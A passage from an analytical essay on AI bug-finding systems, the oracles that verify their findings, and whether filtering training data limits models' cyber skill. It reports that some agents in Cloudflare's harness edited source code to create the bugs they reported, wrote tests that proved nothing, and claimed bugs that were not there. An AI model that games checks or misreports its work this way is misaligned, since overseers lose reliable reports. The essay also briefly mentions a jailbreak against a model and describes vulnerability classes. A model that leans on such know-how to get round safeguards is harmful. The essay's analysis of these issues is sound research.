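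Atlantis also required a matching crash, but it accepted two invalid reports because it matched them to crashes with other causes. Even a perfect sanitizer can't determine whether a crash came from the reported bug.

### Letting the model write down what should be true

If no sanitizer covers a flaw, something else has to define what the program should do. In *CODE-AUGUR*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) have a model write these definitions. An agent first describes what an attacker controls and which properties matter for security, then reads the code. If it suspects a bug, it reports a candidate. If it thinks some code is safe, it has to add the assumption behind that judgement to the program as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to find an input that breaks the assertion.

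When an assertion fails, the agent decides whether the program or the assumption was wrong. It either traces the failure to a bug or corrects the assertion, and the fuzzer runs again. This addresses a weakness of ordinary agents, which run code to test suspected bugs but never check their assumption that the rest of the code is correct.

For example, gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite-navigation receivers, stores the visible satellites in an array with room for 184. Code-Augur's agent judged that the code reading this array was safe as long as the satellite count never exceeded 184, and wrote that condition as an assertion. But more than ten of gpsd's drivers copied the count straight from the incoming packet, so the fuzzer could break the assertion by sending a packet with a count above 184.

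The developers' first fix for a related crash limited only one loop that used the count. A sanitizer could then have reported nothing, because the loop no longer read past the array. The assertion still failed, because the count was still wrong and other code relied on it. Months later, the assertion failed on a legitimate packet, because one type of receiver can report 230 satellites. The developers then enlarged the array. An inferred specification can therefore reveal a problem earlier than a sanitizer, but someone still has to work out what each failure means.

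Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code and Atlantis on bugs from the Challenge and on recently disclosed bugs in open-source projects. Each system had up to four hours and $100 in model usage per target. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| | Code-Augur | Claude Code | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 41 of 63 | 42 of 63 | 34 of 61 |
| Other bugs found | 76 | 38 | 31 |
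| Average cost per audit | $45 | $16 | $74 |

Code-Augur did no better than Claude Code on the list of known bugs, so its whole advantage lies in bugs outside it. Those bugs also had to come with a working input, but Luo and colleagues told them apart by comparing only the top three lines of each crash's call history, which can count one bug more than once. Code-Augur also spent nearly three times as much as Claude Code, so running Claude Code three times might have closed some of the gap.

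Code-Augur found 117 bugs with Sonnet 4.6, of which 45 began with a broken assertion, 54 with the agent's reading of the code and 18 with an ordinary fuzzer crash. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found about 100 bugs, and only 30 began with an assertion. Luo and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek had trouble staying focused on the long task of writing and refining assertions. Both runs used the same fuzzer, so how much this kind of oracle contributes depends heavily on the model that writes the assertions.

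Outside the benchmarks, Code-Augur found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16. Several were logic flaws, including two ways to bypass the access rules of chisel, a network tunneling tool. No sanitizer could confirm these, so the researchers checked every candidate by hand. They don't report how many failed, so the system's false-alarm rate on such flaws is unknown.

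### A second agent as the judge

Another substitute for a sanitizer is a second agent that tries to prove the first one wrong. In the example with 1,000 functions, suppose this reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real bugs. About 8 real bugs and 30 false alarms remain, so 21% of the list is correct. Another reviewer with the same accuracy would raise this to 71%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. If every reviewer believes that an unsigned length can be negative, extra reviews won't remove the false alarms that depend on that belief.

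Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built such a system for its own code. Its *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that models asked to find bugs will claim to have found some whether or not the code has any. A separate reviewer, which had a different prompt and could not report bugs of its own, caught much of the noise that an agent missed when checking its own work.

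Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the later version. Some agents had edited the source code so that their attack would work, then reported the bug they had just created. Others wrote tests that proved nothing. To prevent this, the scaffold puts each suspicion through several checks:

1. The agent that found the bug must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses.
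2. It must supply a test that demonstrates the bug in the original, unmodified code.
3. An ordinary program checks that the files named in the report exist and that the test and the proposed patch are well formed.
4. A reviewing agent tries to disprove the report.
5. A different model later judges whether an attacker could reach the bug in Cloudflare's live systems.

By June 2026, the search had produced 20,799 candidates, and about 12,057 had survived the first review. Cloudflare then added reports from another system, bringing the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 misplaced or unimportant reports left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Almost half of the list was therefore unusable, mostly because of duplicates, even after agents had tried to disprove the findings.

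The share of candidates that the first review rejected fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to giving the searching agents better background information. But the rate would also fall if the reviewer became too lenient, and the published figures can't rule this out because they don't show how many of the surviving reports are false. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many bugs the system misses, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code.

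### Planting a secret for the attacker to steal

For some web flaws, a program can confirm an attack by checking its effect. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that claims it can insert its own commands into a database query. The agent must give the checker two requests, one that makes the database wait for one second and one that makes it wait for five. The checker then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. The agent therefore has to work out how to deliver the commands, while the checker determines whether they worked.

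In *ULYSSES*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) built an oracle for eight such effects, including reading a protected file, changing a database record and running commands on the server. To test for unauthorised file access, they place a file containing a random secret on the server. The agent can read the application's source code but not the server's files, so the only way to learn the secret should be to exploit the application. The checker runs on a separate machine so the agent can't tamper with it.

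Oke and colleagues also tested agents that judged for themselves whether their attacks had worked. They gave the agents synthetic test programs and candidate flaws from two scanners, whose lists were 48% and 54% correct. Only 42% of the successes claimed by Ulysses' agents were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. If all these percentages are comparable, accepting every flaw the scanners reported would have been more accurate than relying on the agents' claims.

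With the oracle, the figure is 100% by definition, because an exploit counts only if the oracle detects its effect. The oracle can't identify which flaw caused the effect, so an agent looking for one bug may get credit for another. It also doesn't cover flaws such as cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in another user's browser, or attacks that only make a service unavailable.

The reliable oracle didn't make bugs easy to find in 25 real web applications. Ulysses produced working exploits for ten when given the type and location of the flaw from a public advisory, but for only four without them. It succeeded on three with Semgrep's scanner results, so those didn't help. Each setting had only one run per application, so the difference between three and four means little, but the benefit of the advisory is clearer.

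In one application, rConfig, an attacker could download any file by putting "../" in the file name. Without the advisory, the agent noticed the faulty code, but a protective component used elsewhere in the program misled it, and it never established that an attacker could reach the flaw. With the advisory, it logged in, downloaded the planted file and returned the secret. Although an oracle can reject a false claim of success, it can't recover a real bug that the model has wrongly dismissed.

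### Does this move the capability back into the weights?

For memory errors, anyone can download a sanitizer that checks whether an input triggers the bug. The model still has to identify the right code and write an input that reaches the bug. A better model will find more of these bugs, but it doesn't need to get better at checking its own claims.

For logic and access-control flaws, more of the judgement can come from the weights. Code-Augur's model decides what should be true of the program, and Cloudflare's models decide whether a flaw matters. Replacing the model therefore changes the oracle as well as the search, which may explain why Code-Augur lost so many assertion-based finds when it ran on DeepSeek. Ulysses keeps the decision outside the model, but people had to build the missing knowledge into the scaffold by defining the eight effects and planting something to check in every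 application.

Even systems that use models as judges depend on running code. Cloudflare says its biggest improvement in quality came from giving agents a sandbox where they could compile and crash programs. It also gave them Semgrep's scanner, but they didn't use it once in a month. This suggests that models can replace tools that point out suspicious code more easily than tools that show what a program does when it runs.

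People still do some of the judging. By Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 open-source vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical, but reviewers had checked fewer than a third of them. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to the security firm VulnCheck, and Anthropic described human review as the limiting step. Faster searching, whether from better weights or a better scaffold, won't get these bugs fixed sooner unless confirmation speeds up too.

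## Which parts of a bug-finding system a training-data filter can reach

A training-data filter changes only the model's weights, not the fuzzers, sanitizers and debuggers it uses. Its effect on bug-finding therefore depends on what the weights contribute and which training texts that contribution came from.

### Security knowledge built into the tools

A good deal of security knowledge is in software outside the model's weights. Someone who understood command injection wrote Jazzer's rule for detecting it. CodeQL and Semgrep come with rules for many known kinds of flaw. Zhang and colleagues report that five of the seven AI Cyber Challenge finalists identified possible bugs by combining models with such tools and with ready-made lists of dangerous functions. In such a system, even a model that had never read about command injection would get a list of places in the code where it might occur.

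Sanitizer reports also contain some of this knowledge, because they name the kind of error and the line that caused it. A model that had never seen a vulnerability write-up could learn from a report what had gone wrong. But a sanitizer reports a bug only after some input has triggered it, so the report helps the model understand the bug and vary the input more than it helps the model find the bug.

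### What ordinary programming text teaches

The agent in the toy parser example had to spot a missing length check, write a Python script that computes a checksum, and use a debugger. C textbooks explain that arrays have a fixed length, and Python's manual covers checksums. Programmers use debuggers mostly for faults unrelated to security. Removing all this material from the training data would produce a model that can't program, and no one proposes that.

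Some of the hardest bugs to find also require little specialised knowledge. The FFmpeg bug depends on the largest value a 16-bit number can hold, and the OpenBSD bug depends on how TCP sequence numbers wrap around, which networking textbooks cover. These bugs are hard to find because doing so requires combining several facts about unfamiliar code, a skill models practise whenever they work on ordinary programs.

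A programmer who is debugging starts from a failure, while someone looking for vulnerabilities has to become suspicious of code that seems to work. Programmers can learn some of that suspicion from code review, but security texts teach it much more directly.

### What security text adds, and how a prompt can put it back

Security texts describe classes of weakness such as path traversal, which uses "../" in file paths and accounts for two of the planted bugs in Commons Compress. A web developer's manual explains how to decode a path, but texts about attacks are more likely to teach a model to examine whether a program checks the path before or after decoding it. A filter that removes those texts could plausibly make the model less likely to do so.

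However, the person who builds the scaffold can write the same lesson into the prompt. According to Zhang and colleagues, four of the seven finalist teams prompted models with guidance from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, when having them construct proofs of vulnerability. These were Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, the FuzzingBrain team and Shellphish, which built Artiphishell. Theori was the only other team whose agents constructed proofs, and its RoboDuck scored the most points for proofs in Java without this guidance, so the models of 2025 could evidently construct proofs without it. The four teams added the guidance to models that had presumably been trained on plenty of security text, so their results don't show how well it would replace that training.

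Such guidance is short. The Challenge's 63 planted bugs covered 34 types of weakness. Assuming each type needs a 150-word description, the whole set would be about 5,000 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5, so sending the set once would cost three or four cents.

Galea Curmi and Wilde provide the best available measurement of what a prompt like this can do. Their long prompt, which included a table of vulnerability categories, helped GLM-5.1 far more than GPT-5.5. The prompt also contained other advice, so the table may account for little of the improvement. Still, the pattern fits the idea that written guidance helps most when the weights supply less of the ability.

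Security texts also describe particular past flaws. A filter could remove these descriptions, but an agent with internet access can look them up, and one without it can often read the project's own history, as Opus 4.6 did with Ghostscript. Knowing about particular flaws may not matter much. A model's training cutoff acts like a perfect filter for write-ups of later bugs, and Shi and colleagues compared bugs disclosed before and after the cutoff and found no clear drop for the later ones. However, the cutoff removes only texts about those later bugs, and the model has still read about thousands of older bugs of the same types.

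Those thousands of examples are probably the hardest thing to replace. A page about integer overflows gives the definition and a few warning signs, but it may not give a model an experienced reviewer's ability to sense which function out of 1,000 looks wrong. If models get that ability from security texts, a filter could remove it, and a short prompt wouldn't restore it.

### The most that a filter could remove

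These considerations give an upper limit on what filtering can achieve. Let v stand for the number of bugs that someone can find with a given set of components when they use them as well as they can. Filtering the model's training data costs them this many bugs:

```
v(tools and full model) − v(tools and filtered model)
```

If the filtered model is useless, they can leave it out and run the tools alone. The second term therefore can't be smaller than v(tools), and the loss is at most

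```
v(tools and full model) − v(tools)
```

Filtering the training data can remove at most what the model adds to the tools. The actual loss will usually be smaller, because some of what the model adds may not depend on the removed text, and the prompt, a search or the project's own files may restore some of the rest.

Some invented numbers, which extend example A from the Shapley calculation, show how large the difference can be:

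| The system has | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Tools only | 20 |
| Tools and filtered model | 48 |
| Tools, filtered model and notes on weaknesses | 55 |
| Tools and full model | 60 |

The limit is 40 bugs. With the filter, the system finds 12 fewer bugs if the user does nothing about it, and five fewer if they add the notes, assuming the notes wouldn't have helped the full model.

For real systems, we can estimate only the upper limit of a filter's effect. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams or a plain fuzzer solved 56 of the planted bugs, and the fuzzer missed 22 of these. A filter that made the models useless would therefore have denied an attacker at most 39% of the 56 bugs. The limit is much lower for C (8 of 38, or 21%) than for Java (14 of 18, or 78%). On V8, between 27% and 44% of the bugs would have been missed without the model, based on the two estimates of the overlap between Big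 Sleep and Fuzzilli.

The Challenge figures are probably too high for the models alone, since the teams' scaffolds and extra computing also helped find the 22 bugs. But every scored challenge came with fuzz targets. If a project has none, a fuzzer finds nothing until someone writes one, and a model may be the cheapest way to do that. The tools alone find almost none of the flaws that no sanitizer detects, such as a website showing customers each other's invoices. For those flaws the limit is close to 100%, which doesn't help predict what a filter would do.

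An estimate of a filter's effect should also count the user's own skill, both with and without the filter. An expert with a fuzzer and a debugger can find many bugs without a model, so a filter hinders an expert less than it hinders a beginner.

### Filtering experiments in biology and medicine

Going beyond an upper limit requires training models with and without the material. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), which concerned biological weapons. They filtered out documents on topics that could help someone make such a weapon, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest, and tested them on related knowledge that is safer to ask about. These models scored much lower than models trained on unfiltered data.

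The removal was also hard to undo. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted it roughly ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if they had a search tool, because the filter had not removed their ability to read and apply it. This is the filter's weak point for bug finding, since an agent's scaffold constantly puts text into the prompt.

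Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, its close neighbour. Instead of dropping whole documents, they filtered individual tokens:

1. They marked the medical tokens in a sample of text, using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical content. The marking covers whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just single words.
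2. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set.
3. They trained new models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, that learned nothing from predicting the marked tokens. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaced each of these tokens, so the model never saw them.

The stricter version worked very well by the measure Rathi and Radford emphasise. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model did, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, and their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Performance fell slightly in biology and was unaffected in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew,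 which is encouraging for using them on much larger ones.

The results on fine-tuning are less clear-cut. Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had gone through "unlearning", a method for suppressing knowledge after training. A model trained with document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues had used, needed only 1.5 times as much. The two studies used different models, texts and tests, so the factor of ten from *Deep Ignorance* isn't a general property of document filtering. Larger models also needed less text to recover, relative to the compute used to train them.

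Neither study measured bug finding. No one seems to have published an experiment that removed security texts from a model's training data and then counted the vulnerabilities the model could find.

### How far the results carry over to a skill

A model that knows C and reasons well could work out that writing 100 bytes into a 60-byte buffer corrupts whatever comes next in memory, even if it had never read that attackers exploit this, because the overflow follows from the rules of the language. Medical exams, by contrast, largely ask for facts that nobody can work out from first principles, such as which drug treats a certain infection, so a model can't reason its way to answers that are missing from its training data.

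The models in these experiments were also far too small to do much of that kind of reasoning. Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, which puts it in the same size class as the model that triggered none of the nine planted bugs in Riegler and colleagues' test. A frontier model might reconstruct more of what a filter had removed.

However, Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept most of their knowledge of biology and still did poorly on the medical exams, so knowledge of a neighbouring field doesn't always make up for what was filtered out. I expect programming to be a better substitute for security texts than biology is for medicine, because finding a bug is mostly reading code, but no experiment has tested this.

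Deciding what to remove would also be harder. Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but they acknowledge that some data builds an ability without containing the knowledge itself. For example, GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Information about vulnerabilities is scattered through code in much the same way. A change labelled "check length before copying" is routine maintenance, but it also shows what a buffer overflow looks like and how to prevent one. A model can learn the pattern if the filter keeps millions of such changes, but removing them makes the model worse at writing safe code.

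A filter would probably remove less of a skill than of a body of facts, but whatever it did remove might be harder to restore through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use a missing fact as soon as they read it, but reading one page isn't enough to make someone good at finding bugs.

Agents can partly make up for a weaker skill by checking their work. A model gets one answer per question on an exam, but a bug-finding agent can try dozens of inputs and use the sanitizer to rule out the ones that don't work. A filtered model with poorer judgement might still be able to find each bug, but with more attempts and at a higher cost.

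### Anthropic's attempts to hold back cyber skill

Anthropic has tried to reduce a much larger model's cyber capabilities while leaving its other abilities alone. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities during training. Anthropic didn't describe the method in the announcement, so the efforts may or may not have included filtering. It also didn't compare the model there with a version trained without them.

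The published scores are consistent with a small effect. Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but scored slightly lower on CyberGym, at 73.1% compared with 73.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also describes its cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, scored 78.8%. If Opus 4.7 would otherwise have scored halfway between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the efforts lowered its score by about three percentage points.

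That estimate is fragile. Anthropic had earlier published a score of 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The same weights later scored seven points higher, evidently because the test setup had changed. CyberGym's task descriptions also include much of the information a model would otherwise have to search for, so the score is a poor measure of finding unknown bugs.

Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company "intentionally avoided training" both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. This time there is also a measurement of bug finding, in the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026). It describes a test with about 830 fuzz targets, much like the one Carlini and colleagues ran on OSS-Fuzz projects. The model gets no hints about where to find a bug and has to crash the fully patched program, then turn the crash into an attack. In a second test,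 the model receives crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and has to produce a working exploit, with 250 attempts per model.

| Model | Fuzz targets with at least a crash | Fuzz targets with full control | Firefox exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 177 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 221 |

Opus 5 crashed about as many targets as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work at the time, but took full control of far fewer. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. It attributes Opus 5's improvement to the model becoming more capable in general.

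The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more useful because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both. The share of targets with a crash still doubled from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and exploitation improved even more. On ExploitBench, which uses known bugs in V8, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. So avoiding these tasks didn't keep either skill from growing. Anthropic says that whatever cyber skill its weaker Sonnet 5 has also probably emerges from general ability.

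Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding bugs but much worse at exploiting them. Leaving cyber training out of Opus 5 may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes only part of the gap to the missing training and suggests that Mythos benefits from being a bigger model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5, so the gap in attacking skill isn't equally large on every task.

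The near-tie in finding bugs may also be partly a ceiling effect. Three quite different models each crashed between 76% and 80% of the targets, which suggests that most of the remaining targets are very hard or that the test can no longer separate strong models. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including this one. Since this test scores both exploits and crashes, Mythos 5.1's lead could come from either.

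These results are also only indirect evidence about filtering, because Anthropic left out training tasks but not necessarily texts. The system card mentions filtering and classifying the training data, without stating that either removed security material. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026 and includes text generated by other models, so it may contain years of public vulnerability write-ups, including accounts of the bugs Mythos Preview found that spring.

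## What follows for decisions about filtering

The three views suggest different answers to whether a developer should filter security texts out of its training data, but none settles the question.

### If the system supplies the skill

Fuzzers and sanitizers were public long before language models could use them. If these tools supply most of a model's ability to find vulnerabilities, filtering would remove little of that ability, but an unfiltered model would also add little to what attackers could already do. A developer therefore can't consistently argue both that filtering is pointless for this reason and that its model is dangerous.

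Fort's version is different, because he thinks the model does a lot of the work but many models do it well enough. An attacker whose preferred model has been weakened can then switch to another developer's model instead of falling back on the tools alone. One developer's filter therefore costs the attacker at most

```
v(tools and full model) − v(tools and best other model available)
```

or nothing, if the other model is at least as good. In the earlier invented example, the full model found 60 bugs and the filtered model found 55 with the help of some notes. If a rival's model finds 58, the attacker switches to it and loses only two bugs. Filtering can matter for the best model that attackers can get, but it hardly matters for the tenth best.

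Some developers already judge risk this way. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, includes Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber skill, which counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This approach is weak because each developer can excuse its own model by pointing to the others. If ten companies release similar models, each adds little risk compared with the other nine, but attackers are much better off than if no company had released one.

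### If general programming ability supplies the skill

To conclude from the weights view that filtering fails, we must also accept Anthropic's claim that the skill comes from coding and reasoning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of filtering on a large model, an open-weight one with 501 billion parameters built mainly for coding, reasoning and agent work. Reflection AI removed collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from the training data, but Beam's cyber skill was still in line with that of comparable open-weight models.

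Anthropic's explanation predicts this, but it's a weak test. Without an otherwise identical, unfiltered Beam, we can't tell whether the filter had no effect or kept Beam from outperforming rival models.

Filtering training data might reduce a model's ability to exploit bugs more than its ability to find them. Opus 5, which Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks, fell behind Mythos 5 mainly at exploitation. A developer could therefore remove exploit code and keep general explanations of weaknesses. This would also hinder defenders less, since fixing a bug seldom requires a complete exploit. However, Anthropic left out cyber training tasks, and not necessarily texts about exploitation, so it is a guess that filtering texts would have a similar effect.

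### If models and tools work jointly

If finding many bugs requires both a model and a fuzzer, weakening either one would cause those bugs to be missed. But a model developer can weaken only the model, and other people keep improving the tools. After an open model is released, its users can keep building better scaffolds around it even if nobody retrains the model. A filter that works well at release may therefore work less well a year later.

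Gondar triggered about a third fewer vulnerabilities with small, cheap models than with leading ones, which gives a rough idea of how much a weaker model reduces the number a good scaffold can trigger. Filtering a leading model would probably reduce it less, because small models are worse at programming in general, not just at security.

### The case for filtering open weights

Filtering makes the most sense for models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts and add safeguards later. Openly available models "cannot be recalled once released", as the University of Oxford (2025) notes in its announcement of *Deep Ignorance*.

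Training an open model to refuse harmful requests is not enough. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that this kind of training leaves the underlying ability in place, so further fine-tuning can undo the refusals. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were much harder to retrain. Stephen Casper, a co-author, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That may be true of biological weapons, but a model that can program already has a basis for learning to find bugs.

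A filter that people eventually get around could still give defenders time. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Kues, 2026) described in July 2026 how Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, found a critical flaw in WordPress, the software behind millions of websites, with GPT-5.6 and $25. Kues held back the details over a weekend so that site owners could update. The write-up appeared on Monday. On Tuesday, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the attack was in widespread use, so the few days' delay greatly helped owners who had updated over the weekend.

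Defenders' backlog would take much longer than a few days to clear, though. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had time to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years. A filter that delayed attackers by a few months would give defenders time to fix the most urgent bugs, but not to work through the whole backlog.

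### Does a good scaffold require an expert?

Filtering is easier to justify as a defense against beginners than against experts, who can make up for a weaker model with a better scaffold. If good scaffolds are hard to build, a filter could stop many people even if it doesn't stop experts.

Even a published scaffold can be very hard for other people to use. All seven finalist teams in the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems, but more than half a year later Chin and colleagues found that these were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis, the winner, needed over 20 cloud machines and was written for a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down.

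Chin and colleagues removed that obstacle with OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs these systems on a single computer. They needed only a little over eight person-days to move the three main parts of Atlantis to it. A user writes one configuration file and runs three commands. In their tests, each project got 16 processor cores for 24 hours and up to $50 of model use.

Published counts of what OSS-CRS has found differ:

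| Source | Previously unknown bugs | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2026 | 10, three of high severity | 8 |
| Conference version, August 2026 | 7, one of high severity | 6 |
| Open Source Security Foundation | 25 | 16 |

The conference version (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) of the preprint by Chin and colleagues doesn't explain its lower count, but maintainers hadn't yet responded to six of the original ten reports, so some may not have qualified. The foundation, which now hosts OSS-CRS, gives the highest count in Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Developers had fixed nine of the 25 and confirmed eight more. Woeste also reports that FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest, 43 of them confirmed.

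A scaffold may therefore require expertise only until someone packages it for others. Team Atlanta found the 25 bugs itself, though, so the count doesn't show how well a beginner would do. OSS-CRS also needs a project in OSS-Fuzz's format with at least one fuzz target, which excludes most websites and commercial software.

### A reporter finds a flaw in six hours

Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, provides a better test of what a beginner can do. He knew the security industry but had no coding experience. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), he describes using two free models to find a flaw, in six hours, in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin on more than 40,000 sites.

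Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested looking for a target among WordPress plugins, where most WordPress vulnerabilities occur, and in particular among those that manage files. It then told Otto to install WPIDE, open its code in an editor and search for a certain term. Otto followed these directions without knowing what the term meant. In effect, a person did the scaffold's job of carrying out the actions the model chose.

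The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's web page makes a logged-in administrator's browser send a command the administrator never intended. Websites usually prevent this by requiring a secret token with each command. According to the technical report *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), WPIDE checked the token only if the page's name was exactly "wpide". Seven of its pages had longer names, such as "wpide#/file-manager", so commands sent through them skipped the check. One such command saved code and ran it on the server.

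The company that received the report confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and a fix followed on 8 November. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

However, the flaw was probably easier to find than most flaws in well-tested software. WPIDE's developers had added the faulty check to fix an earlier vulnerability of the same kind, made public in July. An attack also works only if an administrator visits the attacker's page while logged in. And this is one success, by someone who planned to write about it, and nobody knows how many beginners have tried and found nothing.

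Even so, the case shows that finding some serious web flaws no longer requires an expert or an elaborate scaffold. OpenSSF (2026) similarly says, in its introduction to a guide for developers, that a short prompt with a hint about where to look "can work surprisingly well".

Otto relied on the model's knowledge of what a security token is and where WordPress plugins check it. An expert would already know this, so in principle filtering it out should hinder a beginner like Otto most. But ordinary plugin developers need to know it too, so a filter for attack texts would probably leave it in.

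### What defenders would lose

A filter weakens the model for everyone who uses it, including people trying to fix bugs. Triaging a bug takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, because the person doing the triage has to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw and what they could do with it.

Triage is also where defenders most need help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The Athena coalition had processed over 20,000 findings by June 2026 but developed only about a tenth as many patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

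Skilled people using strong models can fix bugs quickly. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that dozens of its engineers, using models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes in one week. But Diecks's *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026) reports that when the OSS-CRS team checked 630 AI-written patches by hand, 20% to 40% were wrong despite having passed the automated checks. A model that knew less about security would probably write more faulty patches like these, and it would be less useful for reviewing them.

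How much defenders lose depends on where the developer sets the threshold for removing training documents. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, which it could adjust to trade usefulness for safety. Anthropic did not settle how well this can work for information that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Most security writing has both. For example, an explanation of a buffer overflow can help people prevent one or exploit one.

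The loss would be smaller if defenders could use a stronger, unfiltered model that attackers couldn't get. A developer might arrange this by filtering the model it releases openly and giving the full version to vetted users. This would work only if the vetted users included the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

### Restricting access instead

Unlike filtering, access restrictions can treat users differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes how OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for vetted security professionals. Members must verify their identity and accept monitoring. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as building a chain of exploits:

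| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users, without the guardrails around the model | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vetted users | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is based on Sol, but OpenAI trained it further to find vulnerabilities, build exploits and refuse less often. The outer guardrails made almost no difference to this score, so most of Sol's refusals must come from its own training. Sol evidently had a lot of the skill already, since it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench in the standard setting when vetted users' access rules applied.

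A developer that trains a model to refuse requests to find vulnerabilities can still offer that ability to people it trusts. Filtering the training data removes that option, at least until someone trains the model on what was left out. But people who download a model can retrain it to refuse less, so refusal training works as a restriction only while the developer keeps the weights private.

Vetting has its own problems. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fake credentials and that small organisations may not be able to meet strict requirements. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders without removing any real risk.

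That episode also shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic believed the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The restriction ended within three weeks.

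### Who should assess the whole system?

Riegler and colleagues think the dispute was hard to settle because nobody had agreed on how to measure the model's contribution. They argue that whoever assembles a scaffold around a model should have a duty to assess what the combination can do. In their experiment, the handmade parts of a pipeline accounted for most of its success. The person who adds these parts controls the result and can foresee it better than the model's developer.

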